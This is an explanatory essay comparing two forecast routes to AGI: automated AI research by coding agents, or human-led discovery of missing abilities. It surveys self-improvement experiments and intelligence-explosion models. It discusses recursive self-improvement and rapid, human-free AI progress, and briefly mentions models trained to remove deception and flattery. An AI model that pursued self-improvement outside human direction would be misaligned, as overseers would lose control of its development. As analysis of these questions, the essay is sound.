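# Two routes to artificial general intelligence: automating AI research with code-writing models, or building general intelligence directly, and the forecasts for each

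## What AGI means and the two routes proposed to reach it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Some definitions add physical tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the 2026 paper, who coined it independently in 2001. Several large companies now aim to build AGI, but researchers disagree about how it will come. Some expect the research-automation route, in which companies first build AI that can do AI research, starting with the programming, and that AI then does much of the remaining work. Others expect the direct route, because they think AGI requires human research into abilities that general intelligence seems to need and that better programming won't supply.

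Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, presented both views in January 2026 at a World Economic Forum session in Davos called "The Day After AGI". Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, questioned them. In the forum's transcript, Amodei describes a loop in which developers make models that are good at coding and AI research, then use them to produce the next generation of models faster. He said some Anthropic engineers had already stopped writing code and only edited what the model wrote. He guessed that models might be six to twelve months away from doing most or all of a software engineer's job from start to finish. He acknowledged that AI can't speed up every part of the loop, and mentioned chips, chip manufacturing and training time. Even so, he found it very hard to see AGI taking longer than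 a few years.

Hassabis said "we're all working on" the loop, but he doubted that it would close without a human in it. He argued that coding and mathematics are easier to automate partly because one can check the output, whereas a new chemical compound or a prediction in physics may need a laboratory test. He also thought that current systems could not yet come up with the right question or hypothesis, that there might be "one or two missing ingredients", and that closing the loop in some fields might take AGI itself. When Minton Beddoes asked what would change over the coming year, both men pointed to AI systems building AI systems. Hassabis added that if self-improvement falls short, researchers will need to solve other problems, including world models (learned internal models that predict how an environment will change) and continual learning (lasting learning from new experience after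 training).

"Closing the loop" has two meanings here. Benjamin Larsen, an AI safety lead at the Forum who introduces the recording, uses it to describe a system that acts, observes the result and adapts. Amodei and Hassabis use it for the much bigger step of models producing their own successors. Systems that fit Larsen's description already exist, and the debate is about whether they lead to models that can produce their successors.

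### Models, training and agents

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. It is built on a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength, called weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers train the model by running huge amounts of data through the network while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. In many current systems, the weights then stay fixed. Such a model can use the information available to it during a conversation, but it retains none of it afterwards unless the developer adds external storage or trains the model again.

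Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates, using evidence from before December 2025, that the data, staff and compute to develop a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Compute matters here because an AI that writes excellent training software still has to wait for the chips to run that software.

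A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, is a language model that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little supervision. Its developer connects the model to software that lets it open files, run commands and read error messages. To fix a bug, the agent finds the relevant file, edits it and runs the tests. If any fail, it reads the errors and tries again.

### What counts as AGI

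Some definitions of AGI are based on economic value. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is still the standard example of an economic definition, although Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes newer company principles that put less weight on AGI.

The other family of definitions is based on the range of human cognitive abilities. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, ask whether a system matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from a theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, memory, vision and hearing, each worth a tenth of the score. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. These scores are more than a year old. Hendrycks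 and colleagues point out that a system could reach 90% and still have a form of amnesia. Burnell and colleagues use a different set of ten abilities. They would compare a system with a representative sample of adults on each ability separately, so that a strong score on one can't hide a weak score on another.

The Hendrycks definition deliberately leaves out motor skills and touch in order to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors". Google DeepMind's 2023 "Levels of AGI" framework also doesn't require physical abilities, though it holds that they make a system more general, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) objects that the framework never explains this choice, and that physical tasks look no harder to test than other tasks. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, do include control of a body or robot among the outputs a system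 might generate, along with speech and text.

The economic definition, by contrast, includes physical work, since nursing, building and driving are all economically valuable. A system without hands can do only part of this work. Whether it could still outperform people at "most" economically valuable work depends on whether one counts jobs, hours or wages, which the Charter doesn't specify. A stricter economic test leaves less doubt about whether such a system qualifies. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, and they state that these include physical tasks.

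Hassabis's definition of AGI has varied. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, quote his 2024 definition of AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", and criticize it for seeming to leave out physical tasks. At Davos he included working robots. Including them adds a slow step to every route to AGI, because robots need hardware, which takes time to build and test.

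Some researchers would rather measure learning than performance. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. Goldfeder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, a prominent advocate of world models, argue that humans aren't general, so the field should drop AGI as a goal and aim for fast adaptation.

These differences affect whether a system counts as AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that AI systems are already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Of five families of definitions, only the one based on task performance supported the claim. The result under economic definitions was undecided, for lack of evidence that AI was replacing labor. The author did the scoring without a second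 rater, but it shows that two people can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

### The two arguments

The central idea of the research-automation route is about sixty years old. The British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make" (quoted on organism.earth). He thought it more probable than not that someone would build it in the twentieth century, but no one did.

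In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) held that people would have to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both before they could build the first ultraintelligent machine. Machines would build only the later ones. The paper usually credited with the idea of an intelligence explosion therefore starts with something like the direct route, and the feedback of machines improving machines comes afterwards. The modern argument puts that feedback earlier, because a system only has to be good at AI research to improve its successor, not better than people at everything.

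This feedback, in which AI systems build better successors that in turn build better ones, is usually called recursive self-improvement. In the strict sense they do it without human help, but many people use the term more loosely. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies it even to cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines it most narrowly as AI producing better code and designs for the next generation of systems, and treats full autonomy as a further condition that would make an "explosive" transition more likely. A company can therefore truthfully report recursive self-improvement while its staff still direct the work.

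Stripped down, the argument for the research-automation route goes like this:

1. AI systems will do nearly all the programming in AI research, and then the rest of the research too, including the choice of questions and experiments.
2. Companies will put these systems to work on building better ones.
3. Each generation will speed up the work by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of new discoveries and the waits for chips and training runs.
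4. If AGI needs abilities that current models lack, automated researchers can find them.
5. So AI that does AI research will come first, and AGI soon after.

And the argument for the direct route:

1. General intelligence needs certain abilities, such as predicting how the physical world will behave and learning lastingly from experience.
2. Current models lack these abilities or have them only weakly, and getting better at code will not supply them.
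3. Finding them takes new ideas and evidence from outside the computer, and AI systems that lack the abilities cannot do that work on their own.
4. So people will have to find them, and AI that can run AI research unaided will arrive together with AGI or after it.

The two sides partly agree. Those who believe in research automation can accept that current models lack something essential, as they think AI could find it without people. Those who favor the direct route can accept that AI will soon write nearly all code, and Hassabis said he could see the self-improvement loop working in coding and mathematics. But they deny that automating coding would automate the rest of research, or that automated researchers could fill gaps in their own abilities.

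That last point seems to matter most, and the answer may differ from one ability to another. An AI system could test thousands of ideas for continual learning inside a data center, but to learn how a robot hand should hold a wet glass, it would need a robot hand or a very good simulation of one.

One can also accept every premise about what AI researchers will be able to do but doubt that the speed-up outweighs the growing difficulty of research. In that case, automation leads to AGI, but slowly. Another view is that nothing essential is missing, and that larger models with more training will reach AGI without any new idea.

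The two routes can be pursued together. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites recent analyses in which larger scale, new paradigms, recursive improvement and groups of cooperating AI systems may all operate at the same time. A researcher who has a coding agent run experiments on continual learning overnight is pursuing both routes, and most large labs are probably doing something similar. Google DeepMind works on both the self-improvement loop and world models, and OpenAI wrote in 2026 that it expects AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years.

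Two questions remain in dispute. The first is whether AI that can do AI research unaided will come before AGI or needs AGI first. Hendrycks and colleagues define the two separately. Their "Recursive AI" runs the entire process of AI research and development without human input, and it could arrive before or after AGI. The second question is whether automating research would be enough to produce AGI, or whether people would still have to contribute some discovery of their own.

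### How to read a forecast

A timeline forecast estimates when something will happen. A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years instead of naming one. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Hassabis gives AGI even odds by the end of the decade, so that is his median. Two people with the same median can still disagree widely about how likely AGI is in the next two years.

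Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys with a median forecast of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The same experts gave a 10% chance of this happening by 2027. Their median for the full automation of labor was 2116. The two events sound nearly identical, but the medians are 69 years apart, so the exact wording of a forecasting question deserves at least as much attention as the forecast date.

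A conditional forecast is an estimate of what will happen if something else happens first. Amodei ended the Davos session with a loose one, when he said that the progress of AI systems building AI systems would determine whether AGI is still a few years away or close at hand. Forecasts of this kind are easy to misquote. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a forecaster sees a 40% chance that AI can do AI research unaided by 2029. If it can, she gives AGI a 70% chance by 2031, and if it can't, 10%. Her overall probability of AGI by 2031 is then

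0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34

or 34%. She believes that automated research would probably bring AGI within two years, and also that AGI will probably not arrive by 2031. There is no contradiction in that. Someone who thinks her 40% is too high doubts that AI will learn to do research so soon. Someone who thinks her 70% is too high doubts that automated research would be enough. Both may end up with the same later date for AGI, and for quite different reasons.

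## How a code-writing model could speed up its own development

The research-automation route starts from programming. How far programming alone can carry it depends on what else goes into building a model.

Developers build a large language model in two phases. Pretraining on an enormous collection of documents produces a "base model". Post-training then turns it into a usable assistant by training it on examples of good answers and with rewards for success on practice tasks. Researchers also run many smaller experiments to find out which changes are worth including in these large training runs.

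### One cycle of AI development

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, breaks this work into more than sixty tasks in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far AI automates it. At 2, a person still directs and reviews everything. At 4, the AI completes most of the task from a broad request while a person supervises, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement. Epoch AI admits that the ratings are subjective, but the list is useful because it shows how much of the work isn't coding.

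Suppose a team wants its next model to handle long documents at lower cost. The team first has to pick an idea. A coding agent can search the literature and records of earlier experiments and propose twenty candidates, but a person then chooses among them. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people at the company still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote up to August 2026.

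The agent can do nearly all of the next step, writing the experiment. It changes the training program, adds a test of performance on long documents and fixes whatever breaks. The code will run, but the experiment may still be flawed. For example, if the new method gets more training than the old one, the comparison is worthless, but the code produces no error message.

Running the experiment means starting jobs on a cluster of chips, watching them and restarting those that fail. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, set ten AI agents to train models on their own, and found that memory errors, storage limits and queues took up much of the agents' time. OpenAI's researchers say that agents are very good at this sort of troubleshooting. One team there no longer holds office hours to help colleagues with their experiments, though the experiments still have to wait for chips.

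An agent can also plot the results, compare them with those of the old method and draft a report. Deciding whether to trust the results is harder. A small gain may be due to chance, or it may disappear in a larger model. The test may also measure the wrong thing. In RSI Arena, for example, the model with the best score on one mathematics competition came eighth of ten when people compared the models' answers.

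If the idea holds up, the team needs training examples and practice tasks for it, which agents can produce in bulk. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, its Claude Sonnet 5 model had to correct faults such as deception and flattery in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours. The best used just over 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Digital Trends' *Anthropic just showed an early version of self-improving AI* points out that people still decided what needed fixing, supplied the models and chips, and judged the results. Some faults are also so rare or new that there is no benchmark for an agent to work against.

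Tuning infrastructure probably suits agents best, because a program can time the new code and check that it still gives the right answer. When an agent designs hardware, engineers must verify the design and a factory must then manufacture it.

The last step is the large training run, which combines the ideas that worked. Agents can watch it for faults, but at OpenAI people decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. A company can't afford to repeat such a run fifty times, so trial and error works badly. Outsiders also see little of these runs. *Athanor* (2026), which presents a system for automating post-training research, calls post-training the part of the loop that is open to study. Public experiments therefore give little evidence about pretraining.

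### Why coding came first

Programmers have published an enormous amount of code, along with bug reports, discussions and records of what they changed and why. Models learn from all of it in pretraining. Researchers publish less of their process. *Athanor* notes that published reports on post-training usually document the final recipe and omit most of the search that led to it. A model trained on these reports therefore learns from few of the failed attempts that teach researchers what to avoid.

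Code is also easy to check, as Hassabis pointed out at Davos, and this helps in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. In most subjects someone has to build the grader, but in software, programmers have often already written automatic tests that a correct program must pass, and these can serve as the grader.

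Those tests finish in seconds or minutes, so a model can learn from thousands of attempts in a day. Finding out whether a new pretraining method helps a large model can take weeks and a lot of expensive chip time, and even an experienced researcher has completed only a limited number of those experiments.

If this explanation is right, automation should next spread to the parts of AI research where a program can score the outcome quickly. The experiments so far fit that pattern.

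### Three kinds of self-improvement

People use "self-improvement" to describe an AI system changing the tools around a fixed model, improving the process that trains models, or designing a successor. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, prefers a narrower meaning, in which an AI rewrites the algorithm it is running on, and adds that current systems have no special insight into how they work.

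The Darwin Gödel Machine changes only the tools. Its name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the change would help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces them with tests. The system starts with one simple coding agent, which has tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favoring agents that score well and have few descendants. That agent studies its own test logs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. If the new version runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

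After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks the researchers used from SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems, up from 20% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The useful changes were fairly ordinary, such as letting the agent view part of a file rather than all of it, or having it make several attempts and ask a second model to choose the best. When Zhang and colleagues kept the agent that did the rewriting fixed, progress soon tapered off, which is decent evidence that earlier improvements helped the agent make later ones. The changes also helped a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose SWE-bench score rose from 19% to 59.5%.

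The underlying model and the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents stayed frozen throughout. Later systems such as Hyperagents could also change the modification procedure, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). But better tools can't take a system beyond what its frozen model is capable of.

The strongest comparable result of 2026 comes from the company Weco AI. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one agent rewrite the code of a second agent that does AI research tasks, such as training a model to reach a target score. The system kept a rewrite only if it raised the second agent's grade on hidden data within the same budget. In eight days it proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The improved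 agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks, including weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the tasks used to select it.

That run was only partly recursive, because the human-engineered agent did all the rewriting and was never itself improved. Srikanth and colleagues then ran what they call an ignition test of whether an improved agent would do the rewriting better. After 50 rounds, runs led by the improved agent averaged 0.780, compared with 0.782 for runs led by the human-engineered agent. With only three runs on each side, they considered the result inconclusive. Whether improved agents are better at rewriting is the most important open question for the research-automation route, because gains compound only if each generation is better at producing the next.

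AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, works on the training process. A user supplies a problem description, a starting program and an evaluator that scores candidate programs. Gemini models propose changes to the program, the evaluator scores them, and a database stores the results and selects programs for later prompts. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system made one key piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster. That cut total training time by 1%, so the piece must have accounted for only about a twentieth of the original time. AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a common component of language models, by up to 32.5%, and found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool in the design of the company's AI chips. AlphaEvolve had also taken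 two days to find better rules for managing fast memory, a job that used to take people months.

The faster training code did the same calculation as the old code, so it did not change Gemini's data, learning method or goals. AlphaEvolve also did not choose its own problems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the user typically provides the evaluator. Writing a good one can be most of the work, and *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would steer the system to valid solutions.

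Designing a successor would involve every step of the cycle, and no public experiment has covered them all. RSI Arena comes closest. It gave each of ten agents up to six days and 1,000 hours of chip time to post-train the same NVIDIA base model. All ten produced working assistants without a person choosing the data or writing the training code. That looks like progress, since *AutoTrainess* (2026) had found in June that even powerful agents struggled to manage training unless people packaged their own know-how for them. GPT-6 Astra achieved the best result. Its model closed a median of 76% of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's finished version across 12 benchmarks, though NVIDIA's version had its reasoning mode switched off.

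The agents then got three more days, plus people's votes on their models' answers. Eight of the ten models moved closer to NVIDIA's version in human ratings, after Huang and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting, but benchmark scores hardly changed. NVIDIA had already done the pretraining. A real successor would also have to outperform the agent that trained it, and these assistants were far weaker.

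One experiment comes close to Lermen's narrow meaning. In November 2026, researchers at six American universities had a model edit its own weights directly rather than through training. The best edit raised its accuracy on mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another.

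### Why faster coding is not equally faster research

A research project might need 100 days of work, 40 of them spent on coding. If agents make the coding ten times faster, those 40 days become 4. The other 60 don't change, so the project takes 64 days, which makes the research 100/64, or about 1.56, times faster. Even if coding took no time, the project would still need 60 days, so faster coding alone can't speed it up by more than 100/60, or about 1.67, times.

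Computer scientists know the general rule as Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With p = 0.4 and s = 10, the denominator is 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64, so the speedup is again 1.56. AlphaEvolve's 23% and 1% fit the same formula with a much smaller p. The formula also shows why further improvements in coding speed save less and less time. In the faster project, coding takes only 4 of the 64 days, so another tenfold improvement would save just 3.6 days. Similarly, OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take a growing share of its researchers' effort and slow the rest of their work.

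There are two ways to lift the limit. The more obvious is for AI to take over other steps as well. If agents also made the remaining 60 days of work twice as fast, the project would take 34 days, a speed-up of 2.9. With infinitely fast coding alone, it would still take 60 days.

Researchers can also change how they work. The 40% share was measured when code took longer to write. Suppose another way of solving the same problem would also have taken 100 days, 80 of them coding, perhaps because it replaces careful reasoning about a few designs with an automatic search through hundreds. Before coding agents, researchers had no reason to prefer it. With coding ten times faster, it takes 28 days, a speed-up of about 3.6 over the original project. However, code-heavy methods tend to need more experiments, and therefore more chips. OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments in August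 2026 than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but its supply of compute had also grown a lot, so one can't credit the agents with the whole increase.

Uplift is how many times more productive AI makes a worker or team at a given kind of work. In the original example, the uplift is 10 for coding and 1.56 for research as a whole. The volume of code is a poor measure of uplift. Anthropic's engineers merge about eight times as much code a day as they did in 2024, but its staff typically estimate that AI has increased their own output about fourfold, according to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*.

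Acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did in an earlier period. It depends on everything that makes models better, including extra chips that owe nothing to coding agents. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of each year's improvement comes from better methods and half from more computing power. If the methods improve 1.56 times as fast and computing power grows at its old rate, the total is

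0.5 × 1.56 + 0.5 = 1.28

A tenfold uplift in coding therefore produces a 1.28-fold acceleration. That figure assumes that 1.56 times as much research yields 1.56 times as many better methods, which may be too optimistic. METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, regards the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain step. The pace will keep rising only if the uplift also keeps rising, because a constant uplift of 1.56 raises it only once.

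### From automated coder to superhuman AI researcher

Forecasters who expect this to happen usually divide it into stages. In the *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the first milestone is the automated coder, which fully automates coding. A practical test is whether an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The superhuman AI researcher comes later, when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. The stage after that is superintelligence, which is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group now expects less speed-up before full automation than it once did, and the arithmetic of the 40% example is one reason to agree.

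OpenAI uses different labels. It says it reached its goal of an "automated research intern" by September 2026. By this it means a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal, an automated AI researcher, would still work under human supervision, so it could fall well short of the superhuman standard.

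An automated coder would need several more abilities to become a superhuman researcher. Epoch AI gives the example of coordinating five projects at once, across a million lines of code, without a clear criterion for success or failure. But the largest gap is probably research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments are worth trying. Taste matters because chips limit how many experiments a lab can run. If a lab has enough chips for 100 experiments a month, and 5 of them lead to an improvement, even a perfect coder could still run only 100. A researcher with enough taste to find 10 improvements in 100 experiments would double the lab's progress on the same chips.

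The AI Futures Model therefore treats taste separately from coding, and superhuman taste drives the later phase of its speed-up. The model assumes that the value of a researcher's ideas multiplies by about 3.7 for every three standard deviations of taste, so someone nine standard deviations above the median would have ideas about fifty times as valuable. No such person has ever existed to check this against. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) avoids the problem by not separating taste from coding, but as a result it covers only the period up to a superhuman AI researcher.

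The evidence on current systems' research taste is mixed. In Anthropic's experiments, 98% of the methods that Claude proposed against flattery used a single published technique, and the ten agents in RSI Arena settled on similar recipes, which suggests little originality. Yet Claude's methods outscored those of 28 human safety researchers, and its best method against deception did 20% better than the best human proposal. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison was lopsided. The researchers had up to eight hours and no chance to test and revise their methods, while Claude made more than 150 attempts at the deception problem in a single run.

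Many attempts can evidently make up for a lack of research taste when each one takes little compute and is scored quickly, but not in a final training run, where taste matters most and a model has the fewest examples to learn it from. Labs might be able to train models on their own records of past experiments, including failures, though those records presumably cover small runs far better than large ones.

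## When the feedback would accelerate and when it would fade

If AI learned to do all of AI research, including the parts that take taste, the pace would jump, because a company could run far more automated researchers than it could hire human ones. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that one leading company could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers. They divided the amount of text that OpenAI's chips can generate in a day by the amount a model writes to do one researcher's daily work.

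That estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert needs no more computing power than today's models do. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, allows for a much smaller workforce. If the AI needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

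Either way, that jump happens only once. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on whether the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the research. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but researchers tend to find the easy improvements early, so each further one takes more work. If the workforce grows faster, the result is a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms alone keep accelerating AI progress. If the difficulty grows faster, progress slows again.

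### A model with one number

Let S be software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a fixed set of chips can do, and let R be all the research effort that has gone into AI software so far. The simplest model is

S = R^r

The exponent r is the returns to research, or how many times S doubles when R doubles. With r = 2, doubling all the research ever done makes software four times as efficient. With r = 0.5, total research has to quadruple for efficiency to double.

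Once AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, the amount of research done each month is proportional to S, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of S needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, and a workforce twice as large does it. So each doubling takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last.

| r | Research needed, compared with the last doubling | Time needed, compared with the last doubling | Successive doublings, if the first takes a month |
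|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 1, 0.71, 0.50, 0.35 months |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 1, 1, 1, 1 months |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 1, 2, 4, 8 months |

With r = 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 3.4 months. But there must be some limit to what a given set of chips can do, and r has to fall below 1 as software approaches it. Nobody knows how far away that limit is.

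Progress can also be fast while it is slowing down. Forethought works through a case with r = 0.7, in which the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month and each later doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before. Software would still become roughly 30 times as efficient in a little under a year.

### Estimates of r

Before AI automates research, researchers can estimate r by comparing how fast software efficiency has improved with how fast cumulative research effort has grown. If efficiency doubled every 9 months while cumulative effort doubled every 12, r was 12/9, or about 1.3.

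Epoch AI did this for image recognition, measuring effort by the number of researchers, and got a median estimate of 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought relies heavily on this work and also cites Epoch AI's central estimates for other kinds of software: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem.

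Eth and Davidson then adjust the figures by judgment. The data mostly cover the efficiency of training, so they leave out much of post-training and any entirely new capabilities. Each omission could mean that the true r is up to twice as high, so their best guess becomes 1 to 4. But researchers' computing power also grew every year over the period the data cover. For a fixed set of chips, Eth and Davidson lower the guess to between 0.5 and 2. That range includes both explosion and fading, and it depends as much on the adjustments as on the data.

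A newer analysis from Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), has similar problems. It uses the number of published papers to measure research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Its central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% range for language models, 1.1 to 3.2, is entirely above 1, but the ranges for the other two fields extend well below 1. Counting papers also misses ideas that come from neighboring fields. For example, the transformer, the design behind most language models, uses a type of connection inspired by work in computer vision.

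Ho and Whitfill also tried to measure the inputs to research at OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. By their estimates, compute spending rose about 3.7-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and the training efficiency of language models 3-fold. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight, r is about 0.96. This method leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly, so the true r may be higher.

These estimates are less independent than they look. Forethought's follow-up *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* acknowledges that both Forethought papers draw heavily on the same earlier estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. Ho and Whitfill's count of papers also follows earlier work.

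Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's central estimates to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate. Their model defines the returns to research as r = λ/β, where λ (lambda) describes how much the pace rises when more researchers work at the same time and β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas become to find. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last, which is 76% as long with the average values of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months.

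A λ of 1.40 is odd, though, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, since people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. With the same r but λ = 1, the calculation gives about 23 months. But it starts from the current pace, and including the initial jump from the new workforce would shorten the wait. I would not rely much on either figure, since both require r to stay well above 1 throughout.

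### More researchers on the same chips

Because chips limit how many experiments a lab can run, extra AI labor helps only as far as thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), the percentage by which a company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Suppose chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers. If a lab responds by using 3% more chips per researcher, σ is 3 and the two are good substitutes. If it hardly changes the ratio, σ is close to 0 and they are complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other.

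The usual formula for research effort F, given compute for experiments K and labor L, is

F = (a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

where a is the weight on compute. If σ is above 1, enough labor can make up for any shortage of chips. If it is below 1, a fixed number of chips puts a ceiling on research effort, no matter how much labor AI provides.

That ceiling can be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses ρ = −0.2 as an example, which makes σ about 0.83. Unlimited AI labor would then make software progress about 30 times faster, so a year's progress would take about 12 days. With σ near 0, it would barely speed up progress.

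Ho and Whitfill consider the case in between, where σ is 1. There is no ceiling, but compute has two-thirds of the weight, so adding labor alone has only a third of the effect. This lowers their estimates from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between about 0.4 and 0.6, and the feedback fades.

This result assumes that the lab's chips can't support more experiments over time. But as software improves, each experiment needs less compute. Forethought notes that if algorithms improved enough for a laptop to train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run that experiment. The number of experiments would then grow along with the AI workforce, and the full value of r would apply again. This depends largely on whether researchers can still learn what they need to know about the newest models from experiments of a fixed size.

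In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made what they describe as the first empirical estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, for leading AI research. Their two models gave contradictory results. In the baseline model, labor and compute are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not stop the feedback. The alternative model accounts for the growing amount of compute needed for experiments at the scale of the largest models. In that model, σ is about 0, and AI labor achieves little without a matching increase in chips.

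The same history can support both answers. Suppose a lab has ten times as much research compute as it had a few years ago, and its largest training run has also grown tenfold. Each researcher has far more raw compute, as one would expect if the lab had replaced labor with cheaper chips. But the lab can run no more experiments the size of its largest run than before, so by that measure it hasn't replaced any labor. Better algorithms don't help by that measure either, because they make experiments and the largest training runs more efficient in the same proportion, as Chan and colleagues note.

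Some evidence suggests that small experiments are enough. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that pretraining algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. The transformer, for instance, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. Some past progress therefore needed growing compute, so estimates of r from those years are probably too high for a world where the supply of chips is fixed.

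However, labs may have found methods that work at large scale because they were looking for such methods. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that if the supply of compute were fixed, researchers could turn to methods that make better use of small runs. Ho and Whitfill propose a more direct test: give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare what they discover. Until someone does this, limited compute looks like the best reason to doubt that software alone could produce an intelligence explosion.

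Companies will also keep buying chips. More capable AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more compute, and that raises capabilities again. This makes acceleration more likely than in models that hold the number of chips fixed, but the loop is limited by how fast companies can build factories and data centers.

### Data

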